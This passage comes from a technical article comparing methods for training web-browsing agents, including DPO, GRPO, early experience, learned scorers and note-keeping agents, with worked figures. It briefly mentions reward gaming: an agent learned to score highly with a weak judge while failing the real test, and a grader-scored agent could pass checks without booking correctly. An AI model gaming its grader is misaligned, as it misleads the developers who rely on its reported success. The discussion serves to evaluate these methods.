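Here π_ref is the original model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Turned around, the formula gives the reward in terms of the two policies, as β × ln( π* / π_ref ) plus a term that is the same for every action on the page. That term cancels when two actions are compared, so a preference between them can train the policy directly. For a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻, the loss is

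L = −ln σ( β ln[ π(a⁺ | h) / π_ref(a⁺ | h) ] − β ln[ π(a⁻ | h) / π_ref(a⁻ | h) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). In words, the loss measures how much more likely the preferred action has become since training began, compared with the rejected one, and it shrinks as that gap grows.

At the start, the model is identical to its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of opening the date menu and cuts the probability of the misdirected click to a quarter of its initial value. The ratio between them grows eightfold, and with β at 0.5 the loss falls to 0.30. The weight given to this pair in training also falls, from 0.5 to 0.26, so later training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

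DPO suits an agent on a live website because it trains on recorded data, so it needs no further clicks once the search has finished. It also uses the failed branches. Putta and colleagues adapt a proof that DPO arrives at the same policy as ideal reinforcement learning if the probability of each preference follows the true values of the two actions. Agent Q's pairs come from rough estimates and a cut-off, so the proof motivates using DPO here but doesn't guarantee the same result.

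Putta and colleagues first ran DPO in repeated rounds, with each new version of the agent collecting fresh attempts, but found the training unstable. Saving old attempts and training on them worked better.

### What each part added on OpenTable

The first gain came from fine-tuning on successful attempts, a much simpler method than tree search. Putta and colleagues took 600 successful attempts and trained Llama 3 70B to make every action in them more likely. This method, which researchers also call reinforced fine-tuning or rejection sampling, discards failures and uses no critic or preference pairs. At about 14 steps per booking, 600 successes supply roughly 8,300 examples of what to do on a page.

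One round of this raised the success rate from 18.6% to 67.2%, already above GPT-4o. Putta and colleagues then used the fine-tuned model as the starting point for everything else:

| Agent | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 18.6% | −1.48 |
| Fine-tuned on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO on whole attempts, success preferred to failure | 71.8% | 0.93 |
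| Fine-tuned, then DPO on pairs from tree search, no critic | 75.2% | 1.11 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO on pairs from tree search with critic (full method) | 81.7% | 1.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with search during the booking | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| Full method, with search during the booking | 95.4% | 3.03 |

The three DPO rows are alternatives and not successive stages. All start from the 67.2% model.

Training raised Llama 3's success rate from 18.6% to 81.7%, a gain of 63.1 percentage points. The simple first round accounts for 48.6 of those points, or 77%. The tree search, critic and preference pairs that distinguish Agent Q account for the other 14.5. Llama 3 could already make a booking about one time in five before training, and most of the improvement came from doing more often what it had done in its successful attempts.

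The critic seems to account for the largest part of the 14.5-point gain. Training the fine-tuned model to prefer successful attempts to failed ones added 4.6 points. Comparing individual actions through tree search instead added 8.0, and including the critic's ranking raised that to 14.5. The critic needed no extra clicks, so the last 6.5 points came from using the same kind of data better. Putta and colleagues suggest that the critic helps because a booking takes many steps and the critic scores each one, while the final reward does not.

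This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not report a second round of fine-tuning on successes, which would show how much of the 14.5 points could have come from more practice alone. Some of the differences between rows may also be luck. With 500 test bookings per agent, two success rates in this range would have to differ by about 5.5 points to rule out luck, and the tree search without the critic beat the outcome-only pairs by only 3.4.

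### The same gains in log-odds

Percentage points make improvements near the top look small. Search during the booking raises the full method from 81.7% to 95.4%, a gain of 13.7 points. Put differently, the agent fails on 46 bookings in a thousand instead of 183, a quarter as many. Odds, the number of successes per failure, capture this better, and their logarithm turns each multiplication into an addition:

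log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

On the log-odds scale, zero means a 50% success rate, and each increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of success. The first round of fine-tuning is still the largest single gain, at 2.19, and makes up 74% of the gain from training, compared with 77% when measured in percentage points. The share from search changes more. It rises from 18% of the gap between the untrained agent and the best one in percentage points (13.7 of 76.8) to 34% in log-odds (1.54 of 4.51).

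Whether training makes search more or less useful depends on the scale. Search helps the fine-tuned model more than the fully trained one in percentage points (17.1 against 13.7), but less in log-odds (0.96 against 1.54).

The length of the task is a reason to take the log-odds reading seriously. If a booking takes 13.9 steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes are independent, then a success rate of 18.6% means an error on 11.4% of steps. Fine-tuning on successes cuts this to 2.8%, the full method to 1.4%, and search to 0.3%. This model is rough, because real mistakes are not independent and the agent can recover from some of them. But by this measure, as by log-odds, going from 81.7% to 95.4% is a big change in reliability.

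Log-odds, though, magnify noise near 100%. A success rate of 95.4% measured on 500 tests would be compatible with log-odds from about 2.7 to 3.6.

### How many attempts fit in the day

The amount of data collected in "a single day" depends on how many browsers run at once. Fifty browsers would collect fifty times as much as one. Neither version of the paper nor the company's announcement gives the total number of attempts, the number of test bookings, the values of K, α and β for OpenTable, or the number of attempts allowed in each search.

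The 600 successes allow an estimate for the first round. If the untrained agent collected them at its success rate of 18.6%, it needed

600 / 0.186 ≈ 3,200 attempts

and at 13.9 steps each, about 45,000 steps. This is an estimate and not a figure from the paper. It assumes that failed attempts are as long as successful ones, although an agent stuck in a loop may take many more steps and one that gives up early takes fewer. It also depends on who collected the data. A model as good as GPT-4o would have needed only about 960 attempts for the same 600 successes.

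If the agent took all 45,000 steps within the day, it averaged one about every two seconds. At each step, a model of this size has to read the page and write a thought, a command and an explanation. If each step took ten seconds, at least five browsers would have had to run in parallel around the clock.

The tree search added more attempts, and their number is even less certain. Searching 200 bookings with 20 attempts each, for example, would add 4,000. The total was therefore probably several thousand attempts, and more than ten thousand would not be surprising. That is far less practice than the Atari agents of 2015 needed for one game, but still a lot for learning to fill in one website's form.

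The data was small when measured in bits. The verdicts on 3,200 attempts carry at most 0.69 bits each, or about 2,200 bits in total, which is less than the information in a page of text.

### The simulated shop

The balance between training and search was reversed on WebShop, a simulated shop. Yao, Chen and colleagues (*WebShop*, 2022) built it from 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests, such as one for waterproof black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars. Putta and colleagues used 11,000 of the requests for practice and held out 1,087 for testing. Their model was xLAM-v0.1-r, which its developers had already trained on demonstrations from WebShop.

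| Agent on WebShop | Success rate |
|---|---|
| xLAM-v0.1-r, no further training | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuned on successful attempts | 31.3% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 37.5% or 40.6% |
| Untrained further, with search during the task | 48.4% |
| Full method, with search during the task | 50.5% |
| Average person | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning on successes added 2.7 points in the shop, compared with 48.6 on OpenTable. Putta and colleagues are not surprised by the smaller gain, since the model had already learned from demonstrations in the shop and could learn little more from its own successes.

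The paper gives two different results for DPO on whole attempts, 37.5% in a figure caption and 40.6% in the text. The second is probably right, because the text also describes it as 9.3 points above 31.3%, and the workshop version gives 40.6% too. The full training method adds only 0.9 points to that, reaching 41.5% without search. The workshop version reports slightly more, 42.0% with three proposals per page and 42.4% with five. Whichever figures are correct, search with no further training did better than any of the training methods did without search.

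Part of the reason is that the trained agent hardly ever looked past the first page of search results. Yao and colleagues had seen something similar two years earlier with a much smaller model. Reinforcement learning cut its average visit from 9.4 pages to 4.8, and its success rate fell slightly, from 29.1% to 28.7%. In both cases, training made the agent better at quick choices but did not teach it to explore, which searching over possible actions forces it to do.

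In the workshop version, Putta and colleagues let the untrained agent try each request eight times and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. This brought the agent close to the human average of 50%. If each try had an independent 28.6% chance of success, eight tries would have solved 93% of the requests, so the agent must have been failing the same requests repeatedly. The DPO-trained agent, also given eight tries, did only 0.2 percentage points better than the untrained one. Training seems to have made the agent more reliable on requests it could already sometimes solve, but enabled it to solve very few new ones.

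The agent's half-point lead over the average person on WebShop is well within the sampling error of about 3 points, and the people worked on a different set of 500 requests. Yao and colleagues found that some of the paid workers lacked the patience for the task. They had trained 13 workers, and the best seven, whom they call experts, succeeded 59.6% of the time.

### Training once or searching every time

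On OpenTable, the fine-tuned model with search completed 84.3% of bookings, while the fully trained model without search completed 81.7%. The model with search explores the live site again for every customer, whereas the fully trained model did its exploring in advance and attempts each booking only once.

If training took 100,000 steps and each search added nine extra attempts, or about 125 steps, training would save as many steps as it used after 800 bookings, though both numbers are guesses. That is very few bookings for a company that books tables every day, but a lot for one person.

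Other researchers have also used search to train a model that then works without it. In *EXACT*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Monte Carlo tree search with GPT-4o on copies of shopping, forum and classified-ad sites, then trained GPT-4o on the results. They wrote out each search as one long attempt, including the dead ends and the returns from them, instead of keeping only the actions the search finally chose, so that the model would learn to explore and turn back by itself. The trained model reached 87% of the performance of search at a running cost 2.7 times lower. By the same measure, Agent Q's training reached 97% of the performance the fine-tuned model reached with search on OpenTable, though on a single, much more uniform task.

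The agent may have reached 95.4% partly because it could see whether each attempt succeeded during the test. The paper describes a search that plays attempts to the end and gets a verdict on each, and it doesn't specify whether search works differently at test time. If the agent does see the verdicts during the test, part of the gain comes from retrying until the grader accepts an attempt. With a grader to pick out a success, two independent attempts at 81.7% would already give 96.7%. To get the same gain, a customer's agent would need the same grader and a way to cancel unwanted reservations.

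### How far the result reaches

Putta and colleagues generated the OpenTable requests by combining restaurant names, dates, times and user details, so a new request differs from a practice one mostly in the details the agent enters into the same form. The 81.7% success rate therefore shows that the agent learned to use OpenTable. The paper doesn't test the agent on a second booking site, so it doesn't show whether what the agent learned would help it elsewhere. The WebShop test also used new requests in the same shop.

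Putta and colleagues compared the GPT-4-V grader's verdicts with people's and found them more accurate than Llama's, but they do not publish an error rate. Small errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose the grader wrongly passed 5% of failed bookings. Of 1,000 attempts by the untrained agent, it would pass 186, but only about 143 would be real successes. Nearly a quarter of the 600 "successful" attempts would have been failures that the agent was trained to repeat. The same grader also scored the final test, so an agent that had learned to pass its checks without booking correctly would still have scored highly.

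A grader that relies on a single screenshot can easily miss some mistakes. In one example from the workshop version, the agent set the date in the site's search box and mistook this for changing the reservation itself. In another, it kept clicking the same text box, apparently waiting for something to happen.

The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Putta and colleagues switched to a stronger model instead of trying to improve xLAM-v0.1-r, which scored 0% on OpenTable mostly because it did not follow the instructions for operating a live website. A developer with a harder task and no stronger model available would first have to get successful examples another way, such as from human demonstrations, and count that data too.

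The algorithm is designed to repeat in rounds, with each trained agent collecting data for the next, but Putta and colleagues ran only one round of tree search and DPO because they lacked the time and computing power for more. The learning curve therefore covers only one day, and we don't know whether a second day of practice would have improved the agent further.

Finally, even practice bookings have to be undone. Under the grader's criteria, a successful attempt ends with the agent clicking the button that completes the reservation, so after 600 successes someone would have to cancel 600 reservations at real restaurants.

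## Training web agents with and without rewards

Agent Q probably took several thousand attempts to learn one website. Developers have since trained agents to work across many sites. Some of these agents learn only from whether they succeed or fail, some from an expert's demonstrations, and some from the pages their own wrong turns lead to. Each approach needs less of one training resource, but usually more of another.

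### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train web agents on success or failure. Older forms of reinforcement learning often train a second network to predict how well an attempt will go, then compare the result with the prediction. GRPO instead compares each result with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need the second network.

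Suppose the agent tries eight times to book the same table and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. GRPO gives attempt i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average) / standard deviation

which is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, and everything it wrote in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The rarer outcome always gets the larger number:

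| Successes out of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts in a group fail or all eight succeed, the advantage is zero and the group does not change the weights. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets eight successes in 43% of its groups, so GRPO also wastes many attempts on tasks the agent has nearly mastered.

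GRPO limits how far one group can move the model. For each token, it takes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its probability when the agent made the attempt, and maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token that had a 10% probability in a successful attempt earns no further credit once training has raised it to 12%. For a token from a failed attempt, the limit is 8%.

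GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if the agent clicks the wrong date but then recovers and succeeds, GRPO reinforces the wrong click too.

Successes also tend to cluster on certain tasks. An agent with an average success rate of 20% might complete one task in five every time and the rest never, in which case it would learn nothing from GRPO. *MAG* (2026) describes a similar case on live websites. Ten GRPO runs, with various changes to the rewards and the choice of tasks, brought no lasting gain because the agent never succeeded on most tasks. The remedy was to add successful attempts from a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which tried each of the 407 practice tasks twice and solved 139 of them at least once. For those tasks, each group combined six of the agent's own attempts with up to two of GPT-5.5's successful ones. This doesn't help with the other 268 tasks, where the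 agent still has to find the first success itself.

Many developers discard groups in which every attempt got the same reward. This saves computation, but the agent has already made the attempts. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), for example, an agent that operates a computer trains for up to 100 rounds, with eight attempts at each of four tasks per round. The full 100 rounds take 3,200 attempts, or more if new groups replace the discarded ones.

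### Reinforcement learning across many websites

In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small models on copies of real websites, including a forum, a shop and a map. The agents trained on 647 tasks and were tested on 165 others, with fixed rules to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Learning to imitate demonstrations raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate from 6.1% to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised it to 33.9%.

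Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 8.5% to 44.8%, but not all of that gain came from WebAgent-R1, because Wei and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a model that WebRL's developers had already trained. Two earlier systems, WebRL and DigiRL, scored 42.4% and 30.3% on the same test. WebAgent-R1's lead over WebRL is four tasks out of 165, which could easily be due to chance.

Wei and colleagues don't report how many attempts the training took, but Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *OpenWebRL*, where they trained an agent on live websites. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots, made about 54,000 attempts at about 2,200 tasks, or roughly 25 per task. At around ten steps per attempt, that is about half a million steps. The paper gives the number of attempts alongside the first 90 rounds of training, so it may leave out a further 50 rounds with longer attempts.

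| Success rate | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (595 tasks on popular sites) | 52.6% | 60.2% | 74.1% |
| Online-Mind2Web (300 longer tasks on 136 sites) | 32.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepShop (shopping with several requirements) | 33.3% | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| Average | 39.3% | 52.0% | 68.4% |

Yang and colleagues removed practice tasks that overlapped with these tests. The trained agent also did better than the model whose demonstrations it had imitated, which is nearly 60 times as large and averaged 62.3%.

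This approach requires fewer demonstrations. The agent imitated only 412, while MolmoWeb, which learned from demonstrations alone, used more than 278,000 and averaged 51.9% with a model twice as large. However, the larger model that produced the agent's 412 demonstrations had tried each of 15,601 tasks four times. That is about 62,000 attempts, more than the agent itself made during reinforcement learning. The 412 were selected from only part of that pool, so a developer who wanted only those demonstrations could have collected far fewer attempts.

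The rewards also cost money, because a live website doesn't show whether the agent did what the user wanted. GPT-4.1 judged 43,200 attempts in a typical run, for about $545. Yang and colleagues then trained a small judge on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had already assessed. An agent trained with this judge did almost exactly as well as one trained with GPT-4.1, at 68.3%. When an off-the-shelf model of the same size judged the attempts instead, the agent learned to get high rewards from it but did much worse on the real test.

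Both teams needed some demonstrations. When Wei and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, reinforcement learning slightly lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from its initial 6.1%, apparently because the model kept writing incomplete commands and rarely earned a reward. Yang and colleagues' model was strong enough to improve without imitation, but on hard tasks it gained only 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 after imitation.

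However, an agent that had imitated 1,900 demonstrations started reinforcement learning relatively strong but finished behind one that had imitated 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavy imitation leaves a model less able to change. The larger set was also less carefully chosen, so the number of demonstrations may not be the cause.

### Early Experience: learning from wrong turns without a reward

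An agent trained only to imitate an expert doesn't see what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Meta and Ohio State University, address this in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. At each page of an expert's demonstration, the agent also tries several actions that the expert did not take, and the system records the page that each one leads to. For example, an invalid date might produce an error message, and the wrong link might open the wrong product. The researchers tested two ways for the agent to learn from these outcomes without anyone scoring them.

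Implicit world modelling trains the agent to predict what its actions will do. For a page s, an action a and the page s′ that followed, the loss is

L = −log p(s′ | s, a)

which is small if the model considered the actual next page likely. In the simulated shop, WebShop, the model predicts a short summary of the page instead of the full text. The same model then learns to imitate the expert, so its weights already hold some knowledge of how the site reacts.

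Self-reflection trains the agent on explanations. The model sees the expert's action, some alternatives and the page each one led to, and writes an explanation c of why the expert's choice was better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the expert's action together, with the loss

L = −log p(c, a | s)

If the customer has a budget of $20 and the alternative is a $30 shirt, the explanation is that the shirt is too expensive. Checking the price is useful for other products too.

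Zhang and colleagues tried both strategies with three models in eight environments. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as success rates except for SearchQA, which uses a score for the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one:

| Environment | Untrained | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
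| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (using software tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions that need several searches) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (copies of real websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

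Both strategies beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment. Some of the individual gains could be luck, such as the one on WebArena-Lite from 4.9% (8 tasks) to 8.5% (14 tasks). But luck would very rarely produce gains in all 24. Self-reflection helped most with trip planning, where the agent must satisfy several constraints at once. World modelling did well in the online shop, where clicks have predictable results.

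The WebArena-Lite scores are low, probably more because of the demonstrations and the way the harness presents a page than because of either strategy. Wei and colleagues got 20.6% from Llama 3.1 8B on that benchmark with imitation alone.

Seeing the results of the alternatives seems to be essential. When Zhang and colleagues had the model explain the expert's actions without trying any others, its success rate in the shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. They also used the same alternatives for DPO, the method that trained Agent Q, with the expert's action as the preferred one. The success rate peaked at 53.1%, but the training collapsed soon afterwards.

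The gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks in some environments. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the success rate of the agent trained by imitation fell from 80.5% to 63.3%, while that of the agent trained with world modelling fell only from 85.9% to 78.1%. Tool-using agents did worse on unfamiliar tasks. For example, when a function it needed was missing, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded less than 5% of the time, regardless of the training method.

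#### What a demonstration is worth in clicks

The shop experiments used 1,571 human demonstrations. With an eighth of them, about 196, self-reflection reached 46.9%, according to a conference poster by Zhang and colleagues. That is about as good as imitating the full set, which gave 45.3% in that experiment and 47.3% in the main results. World modelling reached only 38.3% with an eighth and needed half of the demonstrations to overtake full imitation. On ALFWorld, early experience also needed about half.

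Self-reflection made up for nearly 1,400 human demonstrations with about 2,300 extra actions. With the full set, the agent compared three alternatives at each of 6,235 pages, or about 18,700 actions, and the 2,300 are an eighth of that. The extra actions are well worth taking if a person has to record each demonstration by hand.

World modelling involved trying many more alternative actions in the shop, about 107,000. Its success rate rose from 47.7% with one alternative per page to 58.6% with eight, whereas self-reflection worked best with two to four. With more than four, some of the alternatives are also good, and the model has to explain why a good action was worse.

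These counts assume that the agent can return directly to any page of a demonstration. A simulated shop can allow that, but on a live site the agent might have to repeat every click that led to the page. If it had to do so in the shop, where a demonstration lasts about ten steps, each alternative would take about five steps on average. World modelling would then need over half a million steps, about as many as Yang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning.

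*DynaWeb* (2026) trains an agent on a model of the web instead of the live web. When the agent clicks, the web model predicts the next page, and the agent learns from these simulated attempts together with real expert ones. How much live interaction this saves depends on how accurate the predicted pages are, and training the web model still requires collecting real pages.

#### Reinforcement learning after early experience

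Early experience also gave agents a better starting point for GRPO. In the shopping environment, GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 47.3% to 80.5% after imitation learning and from 58.6% to 91.4% after world modelling, so the world-modelling agent failed less than half as often. The agent trained with self-reflection reached 89.8% after GRPO.

Without any demonstrations, GRPO improved the same model only from 0% to 0.8%, while Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.8% to 64.8%. This fits GRPO's need for at least a few early successes, although the two models also differ in other ways.

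Zhang and colleagues gave every version the same number of training steps, so the experiment shows that early experience leads to a higher final score, but not how many attempts it would save in reaching a given score.

### Best-of-Q: training a scorer and leaving the agent alone

Biré and colleagues avoid retraining the agent by using a separate scorer to pick one of three actions the agent proposes. The scorer has about 11 million parameters, while the smallest agent they tested has 7 billion. Developers can also use it with models such as GPT-4.1, whose weights only OpenAI can change.

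The scorer estimates Q(s, a), the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a on page s. It learns from recorded attempts, successful or not, by moving Q(s, a) towards

r + 0.99 × V(s′)

where r is 1 if the action completed the task and otherwise 0, and V(s′) estimates how good the next page is. In this way credit for a success spreads back from the last page to the earlier ones. The scorer can also learn from the good first half of a failed attempt if another attempt went on from the same page and succeeded.

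V is deliberately optimistic. If half the recorded actions on a page have a value of 1 and the other half 0, their average is 0.5. But the training method, implicit Q-learning, weights errors by 0.7 when V is too low and by 0.3 when it is too high, so V comes out at 0.7. This optimism makes sense because the agent won't have to repeat the bad actions.

To collect varied data, Biré and colleagues first had the agent pick one of its less favoured proposals at random about half the time. They trained a scorer on the results, used it to collect better attempts, and repeated the cycle. They plot success against the number of "runs", each of which seems to be one pass over the benchmark's 590 tasks, since the 15,112 attempts collected with the 7-billion-parameter model equal about 26 passes. That agent's success rate passed its untrained baseline of 38.8% after one run, or roughly 590 attempts.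 It rose steeply over the next few runs and levelled off at 55.7% near run 27.

The agent appears to have practiced on the same tasks it was tested on, so the curve mostly shows improvement on familiar tasks. A separate experiment tested whether the scorer works on a new site. On Google Flights, the agent succeeded 26.2% of the time without a scorer, 48.3% with one trained on Google Flights, and 42.7% with one trained on two other flight sites and a cruise site. The scorer trained on other sites therefore produced three quarters of the gain, though with only 39 tasks, each success rate is uncertain by about 6 points. Training on the other sites also took more attempts, partly because fewer attempts there succeeded.

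A large model can choose among the small agent's proposals about as well as the trained scorer, without any practice. With GPT-4.1 choosing, the success rate was 54.3%, within the margin of error of the scorer's 55.7%. Even the small model choosing among its own proposals reached 44.6%. So the main benefit of the 15,000 attempts was to avoid calling GPT-4.1 at every step.

Biré and colleagues argue that the agent's proposals are now the main limit. They examined a flight search that the small agent always failed and found that its three proposals lacked the right action at half of the steps. But when the right action was among them, the scorer chose it only 27% of the time, less often than random choice would. The scorer therefore also looks like a serious weakness on this task, although "right" meant whatever GPT-4.1 had done, so some of the other choices may have been fine too.

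### Complementary RL: training the agent together with its lessons

GRPO usually discards each attempt after using it for an update, along with any explanation of what went wrong. *Complementary RL* (Muhtar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that reads each finished attempt and writes a lesson for later ones. Both models learn during training. The agent is rewarded for succeeding at the task, and a lesson gets +1 when an attempt that used it succeeds and −1 when the attempt fails.

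The agent could come to depend on the lessons, and its progress stalled early when every attempt included one. Muhtar and colleagues therefore give lessons to only half the attempts in each group and calculate advantages separately for the two halves. If three of four attempts succeed with a lesson and one of four succeeds without, every success would get +1 in a single group of eight. With separate calculations, a success with the lesson gets +0.58 and one without it gets +1.73, so the agent learns more from succeeding without help. Training collapsed when the researchers compared all the attempts together. The drawback of smaller groups is that their attempts are more likely to all have the same result. At a success rate of 20%, every attempt fails in 41% of groups of four, compared with 17% of groups of eight.

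Muhtar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three environments at once, including MiniHack, a dungeon game:

| Score | MiniHack | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without lessons | 68% | 81% | 72% |
| With lessons from a model that doesn't learn | 41% | 67% | 69% |
| Lesson-writer learns, agent doesn't | 49% | 37% | 13% |
| Both learn, no lessons during the test | 75% | 84% | 74% |
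| Both learn, lessons during the test | 78% | 87% | 82% |

The agent did worse with lessons from a model that didn't learn than with no lessons at all. Muhtar and colleagues think such lessons become outdated as the agent changes, and they also saw advice from one environment appear in another. When both models learned, part of the benefit was stored in the agent's weights and part still depended on the lessons. Without the lessons, the agent kept most of its gain in the dungeon game but only 2 of the 10 points it had gained on household tasks.

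The method aims to reduce the number of attempts an agent needs, and in training on single environments, its curves stayed ahead of those for ordinary reinforcement learning. Muhtar and colleagues don't report how many attempts each method needs to reach a given score. They find that the agent needs about half as many actions per household task, which shortens each attempt, but the method also requires training and running a second model.

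The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in the shop here, but only to 64.8% in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who trained on the shop alone and used different settings. That 16-point gap is much larger than the 6 points the lessons added.

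## Agents that keep notes on their own attempts

Most agents that improve by keeping notes, without changing their weights, build on Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. After each attempt, the model writes a short reflection on how to do better, and the harness adds it to the context of later attempts.

Later systems follow the same loop. The harness records an attempt, a model summarises the record as a lesson, and the harness saves it to a file. On the next task, the agent retrieves the lessons that seem relevant, acts with them in its context, and produces a new record. Some versions don't need a reward. But the summary may be wrong, and the agent may fail to find the right note or may apply a sound lesson to the wrong task.

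### Contextual Experience Replay

Liu, Si and colleagues (2025) built such a loop for web agents in *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*. GPT-4o writes the notes, chooses among them and operates the browser.

Some of the notes describe a page, giving its address, what it shows and what it might be useful for, so that the agent can later go straight there. The others describe skills, such as sorting a list of posts, as numbered steps with a sample command for each. The model leaves blanks for details like the name of a forum, so the same note works for any forum. It also sees the existing notes while it writes, so that it can avoid repeating them.

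To retrieve notes, the model reads the new task and the whole list, then picks up to five pages and five skills. Reading the chosen notes increases the text the agent processes by 6% to 17%.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a map and a site for software projects:

| Source of the notes | All tasks | Forum tasks |
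|---|---|---|
| No notes | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| Human demonstrations | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| The agent's own earlier attempts | 33.2% | 37.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 41.2% |

The demonstrations covered five to ten practice tasks per site, or about 40 in all. On the forum site, five demonstrations raised the success rate by 10.5 points. One task required finding the latest post in a particular forum. The task came early in the sequence, so without demonstrations the agent had few notes and didn't know how to sort the posts. With demonstrations, it had notes about sorting and about the page that lists the forums, and it succeeded.

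In the version that learns from its own attempts, the agent tries each test task once and takes notes as it goes. This uses no extra interaction data, since the agent had to make those attempts anyway. By the end, it has seen an average of about 160 tasks per site. The 33.2% is an average over all tasks, including the early ones, so it doesn't show how quickly the agent improved.

WebArena has up to five tasks per template, so an agent could raise its score by memorising how to do one task and repeating it with different details. To check for this, Liu and colleagues measured the share of forum templates in which the agent solved at least one task. That share rose from 44.7% to 60.0%, so the notes also helped with new types of task, though still on the same forum.

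The agent takes notes on failed attempts too, without being told which ones failed. When the researchers let it learn only from real successes, its score on a text-only version of the test rose from 31.4% to 33.5%. That difference could be luck, but some failures did produce misleading notes. Adding notes from ten sessions in which the agent explored the forum without a goal lowered the score from 37.7% to 35.1%, probably a difference of three tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the agent had jumped between unrelated actions in these sessions.

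The gains were smaller with a weaker model. On the site for software projects, notes raised Llama 3.1 70B from 17.3% to 22.0% and GPT-4o from 21.4% to 37.2%. Llama had more trouble writing well-formed notes about long procedures. On VisualWebArena, where many tasks involve images, GPT-4o improved from 26.2% to 31.9%.

### ECHO: turning a failure into a plan for something else

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method for getting more out of failures by identifying what else the agent could have achieved. ECHO adapts hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning technique from 2017 that relabels a failed attempt as a success at a goal it did reach. For example, if a robot arm misses its target but touches another spot, the attempt becomes an example of how to reach that spot. ECHO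 also lets the model rewrite the steps, such as by removing a detour.

In one attempt, the agent had to pick up a grey key in a small world of connected rooms. It reached the key but repeatedly failed to pick it up. On the way, it had seen a grey star. Three methods then processed the same record:

- Reflexion produced general advice to move efficiently and to use the "pick up" action correctly when next to the object.
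- Agent Workflow Memory, which summarises only successful attempts, stored nothing.
- ECHO stored a plan for the grey star: go north from the start, move towards the star in the northeast, and pick it up.

After an attempt, ECHO's model summarises what happened, lists every object the agent could have fetched, and writes a plan for reaching each one. The next time someone asks for the grey star, the agent therefore has a route to it, although it has never tried to fetch it. If the agent already has a plan for an object, ECHO keeps the shorter plan. A short but wrong plan could therefore block a better one, although Hu and colleagues say this is rare because the model can leave out a plan when it is unsure.

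They tested ECHO with GPT-4o in ten worlds of four rooms and four objects. In each world, the agent received 16 requests to fetch a random object, with up to 64 steps for each, and everything returned to its starting place between requests. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of ReAct, an agent that reasons before each action but keeps no notes, and 42% higher than that of the next best method. ECHO's running average passed ReAct's after three attempts.

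The test suits ECHO well. With four objects and 16 requests, each object is requested four times on average, and on any attempt the agent may pass objects it will need later. ECHO can write a plan for fetching an object after only passing it, whereas an agent that saves only its successes has to fetch the object once before it has a plan.

When Hu and colleagues gave an agent 40 of the invented plans, it reached the goal 34 times. In four of the six failures the agent departed from the plan, and in the other two the plan was impossible.

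ECHO had less of an advantage in a simulated workplace, where the agent has to ask colleagues for information to answer a question. The test had 248 questions across five organisations. Reflexion was the most accurate method, about 5% ahead of ECHO. ECHO and Agent Workflow Memory used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than ReAct, from a typical total of eight. No method was best in every organisation. General advice may be more useful in an office than in a maze, because knowing whom to ask helps with many questions.

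### SkillWeaver: storing programs

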